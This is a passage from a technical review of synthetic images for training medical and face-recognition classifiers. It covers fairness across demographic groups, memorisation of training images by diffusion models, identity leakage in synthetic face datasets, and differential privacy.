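$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* and *TN* are the numbers of infected and healthy slices that the classifier labels correctly, *FP* is the number of healthy slices it labels as infected, and *FN* is the number of infected slices it labels as healthy. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. A classifier that correctly labels 90 of 100 infected slices and 80 of 100 healthy slices scores 0.70.

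| Training data | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Real slices, balanced by diagnosis | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real slices mixed with the balanced generated set | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| All real slices mixed with the balanced generated set | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Balanced generated set first, then 585 real slices | 0.81–0.83 | 0.52 |

Pretraining on the unbalanced set scored about 0.12 lower than pretraining on the balanced set, and never matched training on real slices alone. This supports balancing but doesn't show that demographic balance caused the difference, because the balanced set also had equal numbers of infected and healthy slices. The balance by age was also doubtful. An age classifier recognised the requested age group in only 33% to 37% of the generated slices it checked, while random guessing among the five groups would give 20%.

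The order of training mattered. Mixing 500 real slices with the generated ones did worse than using all the real data, but pretraining and then fine-tuning on 585 slices did much better for the worst-performing group.

However, the claim that 1% of the real data can outperform all of it does not count the 62,829 real slices used to train the generator. The study's test sets also draw on those slices, so the generated images may have carried information about test patients into the classifiers. A convincing result would require testing on patients whom neither the generator nor the classifier had seen.

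### Generated patients as test cases

Fairness tests often include too few patients from the rarest groups, and Ibrahim and colleagues examined in two studies whether generated images can make up for this shortage. In the COVID-19 study, a large generated test set gave the same ranking of seven groups by performance as a large set of real scans. A small real test set gave a less accurate ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.61. But the generator had trained on most of the scans in the large real set, so some agreement between the two large sets is to be expected.

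The CompDiff study avoids this problem by keeping its reference X-rays out of the generator's training data. It estimated one classifier's AUROC for 27 combinations of age, sex and race. For the nine rarest combinations, the average error was 0.023 with CompDiff images and 0.074 with the 6 to 47 real test images available for each. For the nine most common, real images gave more accurate estimates, with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.038 for CompDiff images.

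For Asian women aged 60 to 80, a test on 51 real X-rays gave an estimate of 0.878, while a larger set of 211 gave 0.783. CompDiff's generated images gave 0.777, close to the larger set's estimate. Generated images can therefore help show when a small real test is misleading.

Synthetic images are much less reliable for estimating how often diagnoses are missed. The overall underdiagnosis rate estimated with CompDiff's images was off by 9.7 percentage points, and the rate estimated with RoentGen-v2's was off by 23.5. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that final validation still needs data from real patients.

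### Skin disease

Photographs of skin disease are a harder test for generators because they vary widely in lighting and body part, and many conditions have few photographs of darker skin. In *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models*, Sagers, Groh and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on seven conditions using photographs of either the lightest or the darkest skin, then tested them on other skin types.

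They then chose three of the conditions and, one condition at a time, added eight real photographs of the missing skin type. Next, they kept those photographs and added 32 images that DALL-E 2 had made from them, selecting the images by hand for realism and medical accuracy. The table gives accuracy for the condition that received the extra images. Neutrophilic dermatoses are a group of inflammatory skin diseases.

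| Condition | Trained on, tested on | Original photographs | Plus 8 real | Plus 8 real and 32 generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrophilic dermatoses | Light, dark | 24.3% | 59.4% | 67.5% |
| Psoriasis | Light, dark | 75.3% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | Light, dark | 54.5% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Neutrophilic dermatoses | Dark, light | 17.5% | 31.0% | 61.0% |
| Psoriasis | Dark, light | 24.9% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
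| Squamous cell carcinoma | Dark, light | 27.2% | 34.9% | 57.7% |

On dark skin, the eight real photographs accounted for at least half of each gain. The generated images added between 0 and 8 points, which could be due to chance because each condition had only 37 to 77 test photographs. On light skin, the generated images added 15 to 30 points. They therefore gave the least help to the patients who needed it most. One likely reason is that the dataset had only about 350 photographs of the darkest skin but nearly 1,300 of the lightest, so 32 extra images made more difference to the smaller training set. DALL-E 2 may also have depicted light skin better.

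In one case, adding generated images reduced accuracy. When the researchers added generated light-skinned images of squamous cell carcinoma to the dark-skinned training set, accuracy for another cancer, basal cell carcinoma, fell from 66.4% to 30.7% on the lightest skin. Every light-skinned image in that training set showed squamous cell carcinoma, so the classifier may have learned to treat light skin as a sign of it. Adding images of a missing group to only one class can create a spurious correlation.

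A year later, a larger study, *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models* (Sagers, Diao and colleagues, 2023), used Stable Diffusion to generate 458,920 images. With 32 real photographs for each of nine conditions, adding ten generated images per real one raised accuracy by up to 13.2 points. With 228 real photographs per condition, the change ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 2.0, depending on the method, and was never significant. Adding more than ten generated images per real one did not reliably improve accuracy, which depended most on the number of real photographs.

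In a separate test of telling malignant from benign conditions, accuracy improved for every skin type. The method that worked best for the darkest skin raised accuracy for that group from 76.9% to 84.4%. But each of three skin-type groups had only 32 test photographs, and only one comparison remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

*Diffusion-based Data Augmentation for Skin Disease Classification* (2023) reports a more encouraging result, with similar accuracy from a classifier trained entirely on generated skin images. But Ktena and colleagues found that real images mattered more for skin than for X-rays or tissue, and they got their best results with one real image for every three generated ones. In their most unbalanced training set, with at most 100 images of the under-represented sex, generated images improved detection of three skin cancers, with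 relative gains of 27.3% on similar American patients and 63.5% on Australian ones.

The Australian result has two limits. The generator had also trained on unlabelled photographs from Australia and Colombia, so it had real data that the ordinary classifier lacked. The external test sets had no skin-tone labels, so the study can't show whether people with darker skin benefited there. Dermatologists judged only about half of the generated images good enough for a diagnosis. When they did give a diagnosis, their first choice matched the intended condition 56% of the time, close to the 54% for real photographs.

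Munia and Imran (2025), in *DermDiff*, aimed directly at skin tone. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of growths and tumours and generated 60,000 images, with equal numbers of benign and malignant cases for lighter, brown and darker skin. On a diverse set of 656 real photographs, combining real and generated images gave better AUROC for all three groups than training on the original photographs alone:

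| Training data | Lighter skin | Brown skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Real and generated images | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The score for darker skin improved, but 0.58 is still close to guessing. On another test set, ISIC-2018, AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.61 for lighter skin and from 0.80 to 0.57 for brown skin.

Munia and Imran mention a slight loss on lighter skin in a separate classifier that detects skin tone, not in diagnosis. The classifier's accuracy fell from 84% to 67% for lighter skin, which is more than a slight loss, and rose from 40% to 50% for darker skin. Most of the test sets had no skin-tone labels, so Munia and Imran used this classifier to sort the photographs into groups. If it recognises darker skin only about half the time, the diagnostic results by skin tone on those sets can't reliably show who benefited.

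## Face recognition: synthetic identities and demographic gaps

Face photographs are plentiful, unlike medical scans, but researchers have fewer and fewer large collections they can use without legal risk. Developers built most of these collections from web pictures without asking the people in them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats biometric data as sensitive, and an Illinois law also protects facial data. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 real training sets. Three were never public, and the original distributors no longer offer ten of the other 13, although copies still circulate.

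One of those ten is CASIA-WebFace, the usual baseline for generated faces, with about 494,000 photographs of 10,575 people. Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition*, give its composition as 84.5% Caucasian, 11.3% African, 2.6% Asian and 1.6% Indian. Given this imbalance, generated faces also appeal to researchers because a developer can choose how many people from each group to create.

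### What the training images need

A face-recognition network turns each photograph into an embedding, a vector of numbers (often 512) scaled to length 1. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, a program calculates the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 for most pairs of strangers. It accepts the pair as a match if the similarity is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that it accepts, and the miss rate is the share of pairs of the same person that it rejects.

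Training gives each person a direction in the embedding space. For a photograph of person *y*, let θ<sub>j</sub> be the angle between its embedding and the direction of person *j*. A common loss, CosFace, is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The constant *s* magnifies the differences between scores. The margin *m*, often 0.35, lowers the correct person's score, so the network has to place the photograph much closer to that person than to anyone else. A network that sees only a few people learns only the differences between those few. If all the pictures of a person look alike, it never learns to ignore pose, lighting or age. If two supposedly different people look the same, the loss pushes apart embeddings of the same face.

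These needs conflict. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an existing recogniser to compare the images in many generated datasets. HyperFace separated people most clearly, with an average similarity of 0.64 between pictures of the same person and 0.02 between pictures of different people. Yet a network trained on 500,000 HyperFace images averaged only 89.5% on five standard benchmarks. MorphFace, with a same-person similarity of 0.44, gave 93.3%, probably because its pictures of each person varied more. GANDiffFace's pictures of each person varied too much. Their similarity averaged 0.23, so many pictures that should have shown one person seemed to show several.

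### From a random vector to a new person

The pipeline in *SynthFaces* starts with about 50,000 embeddings of real faces, produced by ArcFace, a widely used face recogniser. It removes near-duplicates, using a similarity cut-off of 0.4, and uses a classifier to label each face by apparent race, age and gender.

All embeddings have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere. A small network called ID-Flow learns to carry random points on this sphere to places where real embeddings lie. For each training example, the program picks a random point *e*<sub>0</sub> and a real embedding *e*<sub>1</sub>, and follows the shortest path between them along the surface:

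$$e_t = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,e_0 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,e_1$$

Here θ is the angle between the two points, and *t* runs from 0 to 1. If the points are at right angles, the halfway point is the sum of about 0.71 of each. A plain average, with 0.5 of each, would lie inside the sphere, where there are no embeddings. ID-Flow learns the direction to move from any point on the path, given the labels for race, age and gender.

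To create a person, the program chooses the labels, starts from a random point and follows ID-Flow's directions to a new identity embedding. Arc2Face then turns the embedding into a picture. It is a version of Stable Diffusion that takes an identity embedding, converted into the format of its text encoder, instead of a written description. Different starting noise gives different pictures of the same person.

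The developers created 28,000 synthetic people in this way. They discarded pictures with odd colours or heavy stylisation, used vision-language models to find visible faults and wrong labels, and removed people who looked too much alike, which left about 15,000 people. Finally, they gave each face and a caption to FLUX.2 or InfiniteYou, which generated images of the person in new poses and settings. The captions came from existing collections, with any description of facial features removed. The dataset has 150,000 images, about ten per person.

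### Text prompts and identity vectors

Most generators in this field do not take text prompts:

| Generator | Source of the identity | Source of variety |
|---|---|---|
| DCFace | A face from a diffusion model without prompts | A second image that supplies the style |
| Arc2Face | An ArcFace embedding | Random noise |
| VIGFace | A vector reserved for an invented person in a recogniser's embedding space | Positions of the eyes, nose and mouth |
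| VariFace | The embedding of a generated face | Age, and a score for how far a picture may depart from the person's usual look |
| GANDiffFace | Six pictures from an older generator, StyleGAN3 | Text prompts to Stable Diffusion |
| SynthFaces, final stage | An Arc2Face picture | Text prompts to FLUX.2 or InfiniteYou |

Results from the first four apply only indirectly to text-to-image models. They test whether a network can learn to recognise people from diffusion images, but a prompt such as "a photo of a woman" doesn't specify an identity to keep the same across images. GANDiffFace solves this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion separately for each invented person, which takes a lot of compute.

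*SynthFaces* tests on a small scale whether prompts alone can produce balanced and varied faces. The researchers used a fast version of FLUX.2 to generate 1,000 faces from a generic prompt and 1,000 from prompts that cycled through demographic descriptions, and they generated another 1,000 with ID-Flow. They measured imbalance as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares, and variety as the average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) from each face to its nearest neighbour.

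| Method | Imbalance | Distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, generic prompt | 0.891 | 0.257 |
| FLUX.2, balanced prompts | 0.101 | 0.201 |
| ID-Flow | 0.037 | 0.751 |

Balanced prompts corrected most of the imbalance, but the faces became even more alike. A distance of 0.201 means that a typical face had a similarity of about 0.80 to at least one face labelled as a different person, twice the cut-off for duplicates among the real faces. More detailed prompts or the full version of FLUX.2 might do better, but a recognition dataset built from these prompts would contain far fewer distinct people than its labels suggest.

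### Accuracy against real photographs

Vidal and colleagues trained the same type of network on several datasets and tested it on real photographs. LFW is the easiest benchmark in the table. CPLFW and CFP-FP test recognition across changes in pose, and CALFW and AgeDB test it across changes in age. The IJB-B and IJB-C scores are the shares of same-person pairs that the network accepts when it wrongly accepts only one in 10,000 pairs of different people. TinyFace uses low-resolution images, and its score is how often the network's top match is correct. All figures are percentages.

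| Training set | LFW | CPLFW | CFP-FP | CALFW | AgeDB | IJB-B | IJB-C | TinyFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M (real) | 99.8 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 95.9 | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 73.8 |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 99.3 | 89.7 | 97.1 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 82.6 | 86.7 | 57.6 |
| Arc2Face | 99.5 | 92.5 | 97.6 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 89.1 | 92.7 | 65.7 |
| DCFace | 98.9 | 87.0 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 79.8 | 83.6 | 53.9 |
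| Vec2Face | 98.8 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 62.2 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| GANDiffFace | 94.1 | 74.4 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 68.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 39.8 |

Some differences between the datasets appear only on the harder benchmarks. DCFace and Vec2Face (which uses neither text nor diffusion) score almost the same on the first five benchmarks, but Vec2Face is 27 points behind on IJB-C. GANDiffFace, the only text-driven dataset here, has a tolerable score on LFW but fails almost completely on IJB-C. This result comes from one method with poorly separated identities, so it does not rule out better text-driven datasets.

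Arc2Face beats CASIA-WebFace on all eight tests, but its developers trained it on a restored version of WebFace42M, a collection of 42 million photographs. WebFace4M, a subset of that collection, beats Arc2Face on all eight. The 1.3-million-image version of DCFace in the table trails CASIA-WebFace, the main source of its generator's training data, on every test. Real images from the generator's training data also beat synthetic ones in Geng and colleagues' aircraft experiment.

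Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared datasets by size, mostly using scores from the original papers. The figures are averages over the five easier benchmarks for a smaller network, ResNet-50:

| Training set | About 500,000 images | Largest set reported |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 94.7% | – |
| VariFace | 94.1% | 95.7% (6 million) |
| VIGFace | 92.6% | 94.9% (6 million) |
| Arc2Face | 91.7% | 93.1% (1.2 million) |
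| DCFace | 89.6% | 91.2% (1.2 million) |

No generated dataset matched CASIA-WebFace at equal size, but VariFace and VIGFace outperformed it with about 12 times as many images. *VariFace* (2024) presents its results as proof that synthetic faces can support accurate and fair recognition, and it is impressive that a generator trained on CASIA-WebFace produced a more useful dataset than the original. However, training on MS1MV2, a real dataset of 5.8 million photographs, gives about half as many errors as training on the largest VariFace set, with 98.7% accuracy on LFW, CFP-FP and AgeDB compared with 97.2%. Vidal and colleagues could not test VariFace or VIGFace on IJB-C or TinyFace because the images had not been released.

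Competitions show similar progress. In the first FRCSyn challenge, which used DCFace and GANDiffFace images, the best results came from mixing real and synthetic data. In the second, also in 2024, some teams trained models on synthetic data alone that outperformed models trained on real data. The organisers of another competition, SDFR, banned generators trained on real faces with identity labels, which excluded DCFace. According to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, the SDFR winners used 1.7 million images but did only slightly better than an existing dataset, IDiff-Face, with 500,000. The generators behind the strongest results may therefore depend heavily on labelled photographs of real people.

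### Whether equal counts give equal error rates

Early reports on demographic balancing were encouraging. The survey *Synthetic Data in Human Analysis* (2022) describes a method that changed the apparent age, skin tone and gender of faces in a training set. Adding the altered faces raised a recogniser's true positive rate for dark-skinned women over 60 by 20%.

Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, tested equal counts more directly. Their classifier labelled 8,290 of the 10,000 people in DCFace as Caucasian and only 252 as African. They used the same generator to create more people until they had 1,250 in each of four groups, and did the same with IDiff-Face. They then trained recognisers and tested them on RFW, a benchmark of real faces with a separate test for each group. The last column shows the highest group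 error rate divided by the lowest.

| Training set (5,000 people) | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Largest gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCFace, balanced | 70.0% | 74.8% | 82.2% | 77.8% | 12.2 points | 1.7 |
| IDiff-Face, balanced | 72.0% | 76.9% | 81.2% | 78.0% | 9.3 points | 1.5 |
| BUPT-Balancedface (real), balanced | 68.1% | 71.7% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 7.3 points | 1.3 |
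| CASIA-WebFace (real), unbalanced | 81.3% | 80.6% | 89.8% | 84.6% | 9.2 points | 1.9 |

Equal counts across demographic groups did not give equal error rates, even with real photographs. Which dataset looks least fair also depends on the measure: DCFace has the largest gap in percentage points, but CASIA-WebFace has the highest error ratio. The ratios Atzori and colleagues print are much closer to 1 because they match ratios of accuracies, not errors. Accuracy on African faces was nevertheless highest with CASIA-WebFace, which is unbalanced. Atzori and colleagues give its Caucasian share as 63.4%, well below the 84.5% that Vidal and colleagues report.

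Atzori and colleagues did not train on an unbalanced DCFace set of the same size, so we can't tell how much balancing helped. Training on 5,000 real people from BUPT-Balancedface and 5,000 synthetic identities from the balanced IDiff-Face set gave 79.5% accuracy for African faces, compared with 72.7% for 10,000 real people. But accuracy rose for all four groups, and the largest gap between them narrowed only from 6.7 to 6.4 points.

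In the RFW results that Borsukiewicz and colleagues collected, training on VariFace gave accuracies of 93.6% for African faces, 91.8% for Asian, 95.9% for Caucasian and 93.3% for Indian. The largest gap was 4.1 points, about half the 7.9-point gap for CASIA-WebFace. VariFace's developers balanced the groups, but they also used the Vendi score to make new identities differ more from one another, so the smaller gap may come from variety as much as from balance. GANDiffFace also has balanced groups, but its gap was 10.8 points.

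### Why people from a rare group may look alike

Most of the look-alikes that SynthFaces' developers found among their generated people belonged to combinations of race and age that were rare in ID-Flow's training data. If only 100 of the 50,000 real embeddings belong to such a combination, ID-Flow has just 100 examples from which to learn how much these faces differ, and a request for 1,000 new people places an average of ten near each one. Even if every group has the same number of generated people, the recogniser gets fewer real differences to learn from in the rare groups, and the loss may force it to separate near-copies by irrelevant details.

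Filtering out the look-alikes raised the imbalance by age from 0.0001 to 0.12, because the filters discarded more people from some age groups than from others.

The embeddings may add to the problem. If a recogniser places the faces of one group close together, its embeddings give a generator less information about how those people differ. Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, found such a pattern in a compact recogniser trained on WebFace4M, whose false match rate on RFW was ten times as high for African faces as for Caucasian ones.

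In that study, Luevano and colleagues mainly aimed to make recognisers work on small, blurred faces. They shrank real training photographs to 56 or 28 pixels and enlarged them again. These images show real people, so the study does not test generated identities, but it does test whether better accuracy reduces disparity. Training on the 56-pixel images raised the average precision on TinyFace from 52.6% to 54.7%. The table gives false match rates on full-resolution RFW photographs. The Gini index is 0 when all groups have the same rate and rises as the rates become less equal.

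| Training photographs | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74% | 0.27% | 0.07% | 0.37% | 0.37 |
| Shrunk to 56 pixels | 1.10% | 0.53% | 0.03% | 0.60% | 0.36 |
| Shrunk to 28 pixels | 1.37% | 0.60% | 0.00% | 0.80% | 0.39 |

The Gini index hardly changed with the 56-pixel images, although false matches became about 1.5 times as common for African faces and twice as common for Asian faces. When the test photographs were also blurred, the index rose in some comparisons and fell in others. Small changes in the index mean little because each group had only about 3,000 pairs of different people, and the Caucasian figures rest on at most two false matches. African faces had the highest false match rate in all nine comparisons.

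### Parity in a weaker recogniser

*SynthFaces* reports the most equal error rates of the recent generated datasets. For this test, the researchers used only ID-Flow and Arc2Face, without the text-driven final stage, and made 50 images of each of 10,000 people. They set the recogniser's threshold so that its overall false match rate was 0.1%, and calculated for each group *g*

$$r_g = \frac{\text{miss rate for group } g}{\text{miss rate for everyone}}$$

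A value of 1 means the group's miss rate equals the overall rate. The table gives the highest value for any racial group, averaged over five standard benchmarks, and the highest for any group on BFW, a benchmark balanced by race and gender.

| Training set | Worst ratio, standard benchmarks | Worst ratio, BFW | Accuracy, standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthFaces | 1.10 | 1.01 | 76.4% |
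| HyperFace | 1.28 | 1.10 | 88.4% |
| Vec2Face | 1.53 | 1.06 | 93.5% |

The fall from 1.53 to 1.10 is 28%, although the paper gives it as 40%. A larger problem is that the SynthFaces recogniser has an average accuracy of only 76.4%, so it probably misses many same-person pairs at such a strict threshold, which would pull its ratio towards 1. No group can have a miss rate above 100%, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the overall miss rate. A recogniser that misses 80% of same-person pairs cannot score above 1.25, however unfair it is, while one that misses 5% could score as high as 20.

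The SynthFaces recogniser also used a larger network than the Vec2Face one, and the researchers did not train a version of it on an unbalanced set from the same pipeline. Comparing the two versions on each group's miss rate and false match rate would show what the balancing achieved. *SynthFaces* acknowledges that Arc2Face and Flux carry biases from their own training data.

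## Whether generated images protect privacy and consent

Hospitals and developers of face-recognition systems often choose generated images because they expect to share them freely. A generated face seems to show no real person who could object to its use. If a generator learns only general patterns, such as how light falls on a cheek or how fluid looks in a lung, publishing its images exposes no one. In *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz and colleagues argue that synthetic face-recognition datasets can stop people's photographs from being used without their consent and still give competitive accuracy.

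Generated images fail to protect privacy when the generator has memorised particular training images and reproduces them almost exactly. Known rates of this range from a few images per 10,000 prompts to more than half of a generator's output. Consent is a separate issue, because even a generator that memorised nothing could have been trained on images from people who never agreed to it.

### Photographs that generators memorised

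Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for memorised photographs in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each. Among the 175 million pictures, they found near-copies of 109 training images, or about one for every 3,200 captions. In 58% of the copied images, the main subject was a recognisable person.

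Most of the training images that researchers recovered from Stable Diffusion appeared at least 100 times in its training data. The researchers had chosen heavily duplicated images to test, so this result is weak evidence about a photograph that appears once. When they tried the 10,000 training images least like the rest, they recovered none.

Google's Imagen did worse, reproducing 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images. That rate isn't directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's, because the Imagen test covered only those 1,000 images. But Imagen also reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images, each of which appeared only once in its training data. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller dataset.

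Removing duplicate training images only partly reduces memorisation. In an experiment with small diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, removing 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 training images reduced the number of memorised images from 1,280 to 986.

These counts use a strict definition of memorisation, which excludes a new but recognisable picture of Barack Obama, for example. A new picture of a private person could still harm that person. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, found that Stable Diffusion also combines foregrounds and backgrounds that it has memorised separately. A search for copies of whole images can miss these combinations.

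Researchers are still studying memorisation in Stable Diffusion, and *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces it to the vectors the text encoder produces. Outsiders can't easily repeat the count of memorised images for newer generators whose training data is undisclosed, because they need the original photographs to recognise a copy.

### Copies of patients' scans

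Medical generators often learn from far fewer images and memorise far more of them. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained diffusion models without text prompts on four sets of scans, then generated as many scans as each set contained. They set a threshold for copying by matching each training scan with its closest counterpart among real scans the generator had not seen, and only 5% of these pairs exceeded it.

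| Scans | Training scans | Training scans memorised | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT of coronary arteries | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| MRI of knees | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| MRI of brains | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

The ranges cover two generators. Copies include versions that are rotated, flipped or slightly different in contrast. More training data, more augmentation and smaller networks reduced memorisation, while training for too long increased it. A hospital with a few hundred scans of a rare disease has a strong reason to generate more, but is also the most likely to publish copies of its patients' scans.

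In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) tested eleven text-to-image generators, including recent ones. Nine were general-purpose generators that they fine-tuned on 237,388 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the collection RoentGen-v2 was trained on, and two were existing X-ray generators. They generated ten images from the caption of each of 2,000 training X-rays. A separate network judged whether each generated image showed the same patient as the original. The researchers classed an X-ray as high-risk if the network gave any of its ten images a score above 0.85 out of 1.

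The table shows seven of the generators. The last column gives the average AUROC of a classifier trained on 20,000 real and 20,000 generated X-rays. With real X-rays alone, the average AUROC was 0.73.

| Generator | High-risk X-rays | Classifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 24.9% | 0.76 |
| Sana | 22.1% | 0.76 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 22.1% | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 19.6% | 0.75 |
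| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 11.8% | 0.73 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 11.2% | 0.73 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 9.8% | 0.73 |

The three safest generators did not improve the classifier. Dutt and colleagues fine-tuned these three with LoRA instead of retraining the whole network, which probably made them less able to memorise patients but also to learn what X-rays look like. Their lower risk therefore doesn't show that newer generators are more private.

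Dutt and colleagues conclude that an average generated X-ray carries about the same risk of identifying a patient as a real one. Pairs of real X-rays from the same patient scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. This comparison overstates the risk, because each generated score is the highest of ten attempts. The high-risk percentages would also be easier to interpret next to a figure for patients whose X-rays the generator had never seen, since the network may give some of them high scores too.

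Generated X-rays that showed disease carried a higher privacy risk than healthy-looking ones. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* reports a similar pattern in brain scans, where generated tumours resembled training cases more closely than generated healthy anatomy did. A tumour's shape and position are more distinctive than healthy anatomy, so a generator has fewer similar examples to blend it with.

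Removing names from the records is not enough to protect patients' privacy, because a brain scan can show the patient's facial features (*Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis*). Anonymising the reports can even weaken privacy. According to *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025), the traces that de-identification leaves in captions increase memorisation in chest X-ray generators.

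### Real people in synthetic face datasets

A synthetic face can expose a real person without copying a photograph, by showing that person in a new pose. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) compared six synthetic face datasets with the real photographs used to train their generators. They examined the 1,500 most similar pairs for each dataset and found real people in all six. One dataset, DCFace, still contained some faces that were too close to the training data, even though its developers had filtered for them.

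The researchers did not report a leakage rate because similarity scores alone were unreliable. Nearly every synthetic face matched a real one at the threshold they used, but some of the closest pairs showed young children, who are hard for both people and software to tell apart, and others contained no face at all. The researchers reported only cases that several human observers agreed on.

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) showed in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* that such thresholds can be misleading. They tested nine synthetic datasets with a threshold meant to produce false matches in 0.1% of pairs. Almost every synthetic image matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, even when the generator had never used that collection. Chance can explain much of this. If an invented face has a 0.1% chance of matching each of the collection's 10,575 people, it will match about 11 of them on average.

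Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore ask whether synthetic people are closer to real people than real people are to one another. For each of *n* synthetic people, they find the similarity *x*<sub>i</sub> to the closest real person. They also find each real person's similarity to the closest other real person. The Scaled Overlap score is

$$\text{SO} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)$$

where *F*(*x*) is the share of real people whose closest match has a similarity below *x*. Suppose four real people have closest matches at 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, and two synthetic people have theirs at 0.38 and 0.50. The first synthetic person exceeds two of the four and the second exceeds all four, so the score is 75. A score of 50 means that synthetic people are no closer to real ones than real people are to one another.

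Three datasets scored above 50 against collections used to make them: CemiFace at 93.3, SFace2 at 68.5 and IDNet at 57.1. In CemiFace, five of the 55 images of each supposedly synthetic person were real photographs, and the dataset still scored 89 after the researchers removed them. The leak came mainly from the real faces that CemiFace's developers had used to specify identities, so checking only the generator's training images would have missed it.

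The other six datasets scored below 50, which is reassuring overall, but an average over thousands of identities can hide a few serious leaks from the source photographs. DCFace, for example, scored at most 45.3, although Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel had found recognisable people in it. None of the nine datasets came from text prompts alone, so the scores apply only indirectly to text-to-image generators.

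A recogniser trained on synthetic faces can also reveal where its training data came from. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained eleven recognisers, each on a different synthetic dataset. Using only the recognisers' outputs, they correctly identified the synthetic dataset all eleven times and a real dataset the generator had used six times. The second result is weaker because every generator had used the real datasets CASIA-WebFace or FFHQ, or both, so someone who knew this and guessed between the two would also be right six times on average. Neither test identifies individual people.

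### What differential privacy guarantees

Developers can filter out generated images that look too much like real ones, but a filter catches only the resemblances that its similarity measure detects. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one training image can affect the generator. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one image, and for any set *S* of possible results,

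$$P(M(D) \in S) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee, with lower values giving more protection. Delta (δ) is a very small allowance for failure. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that your photograph was in the training data, and then studies the generator. The table shows how confident that person can become that your photograph was included, if δ is 0.

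| ε | Largest change in any result's probability | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.995% |

The guarantee also covers any number of images the generator produces. But it usually protects each training image rather than each person. CASIA-WebFace has about 47 photographs of each person, so an ε of 1 per photograph could amount to an ε of 47 for the person, which guarantees almost nothing.

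During training, the usual method computes a separate gradient, or suggested change to the network's weights, for each image. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *C*, sums the gradients for a batch of images, and adds random noise in proportion to *C*. The limit keeps any single image from changing the weights much, and the noise hides the small change it does make.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues could not train diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with differential privacy, even at an ε of about 50, which offers practically no formal protection. In the same year, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues had more success in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* by starting from generators already trained on ImageNet. At an ε of 10, a classifier trained on their generated CIFAR-10 images reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for the best earlier private method.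 On microscope images of tissue, accuracy was 91.1%, about 5 points below the best result from real images.

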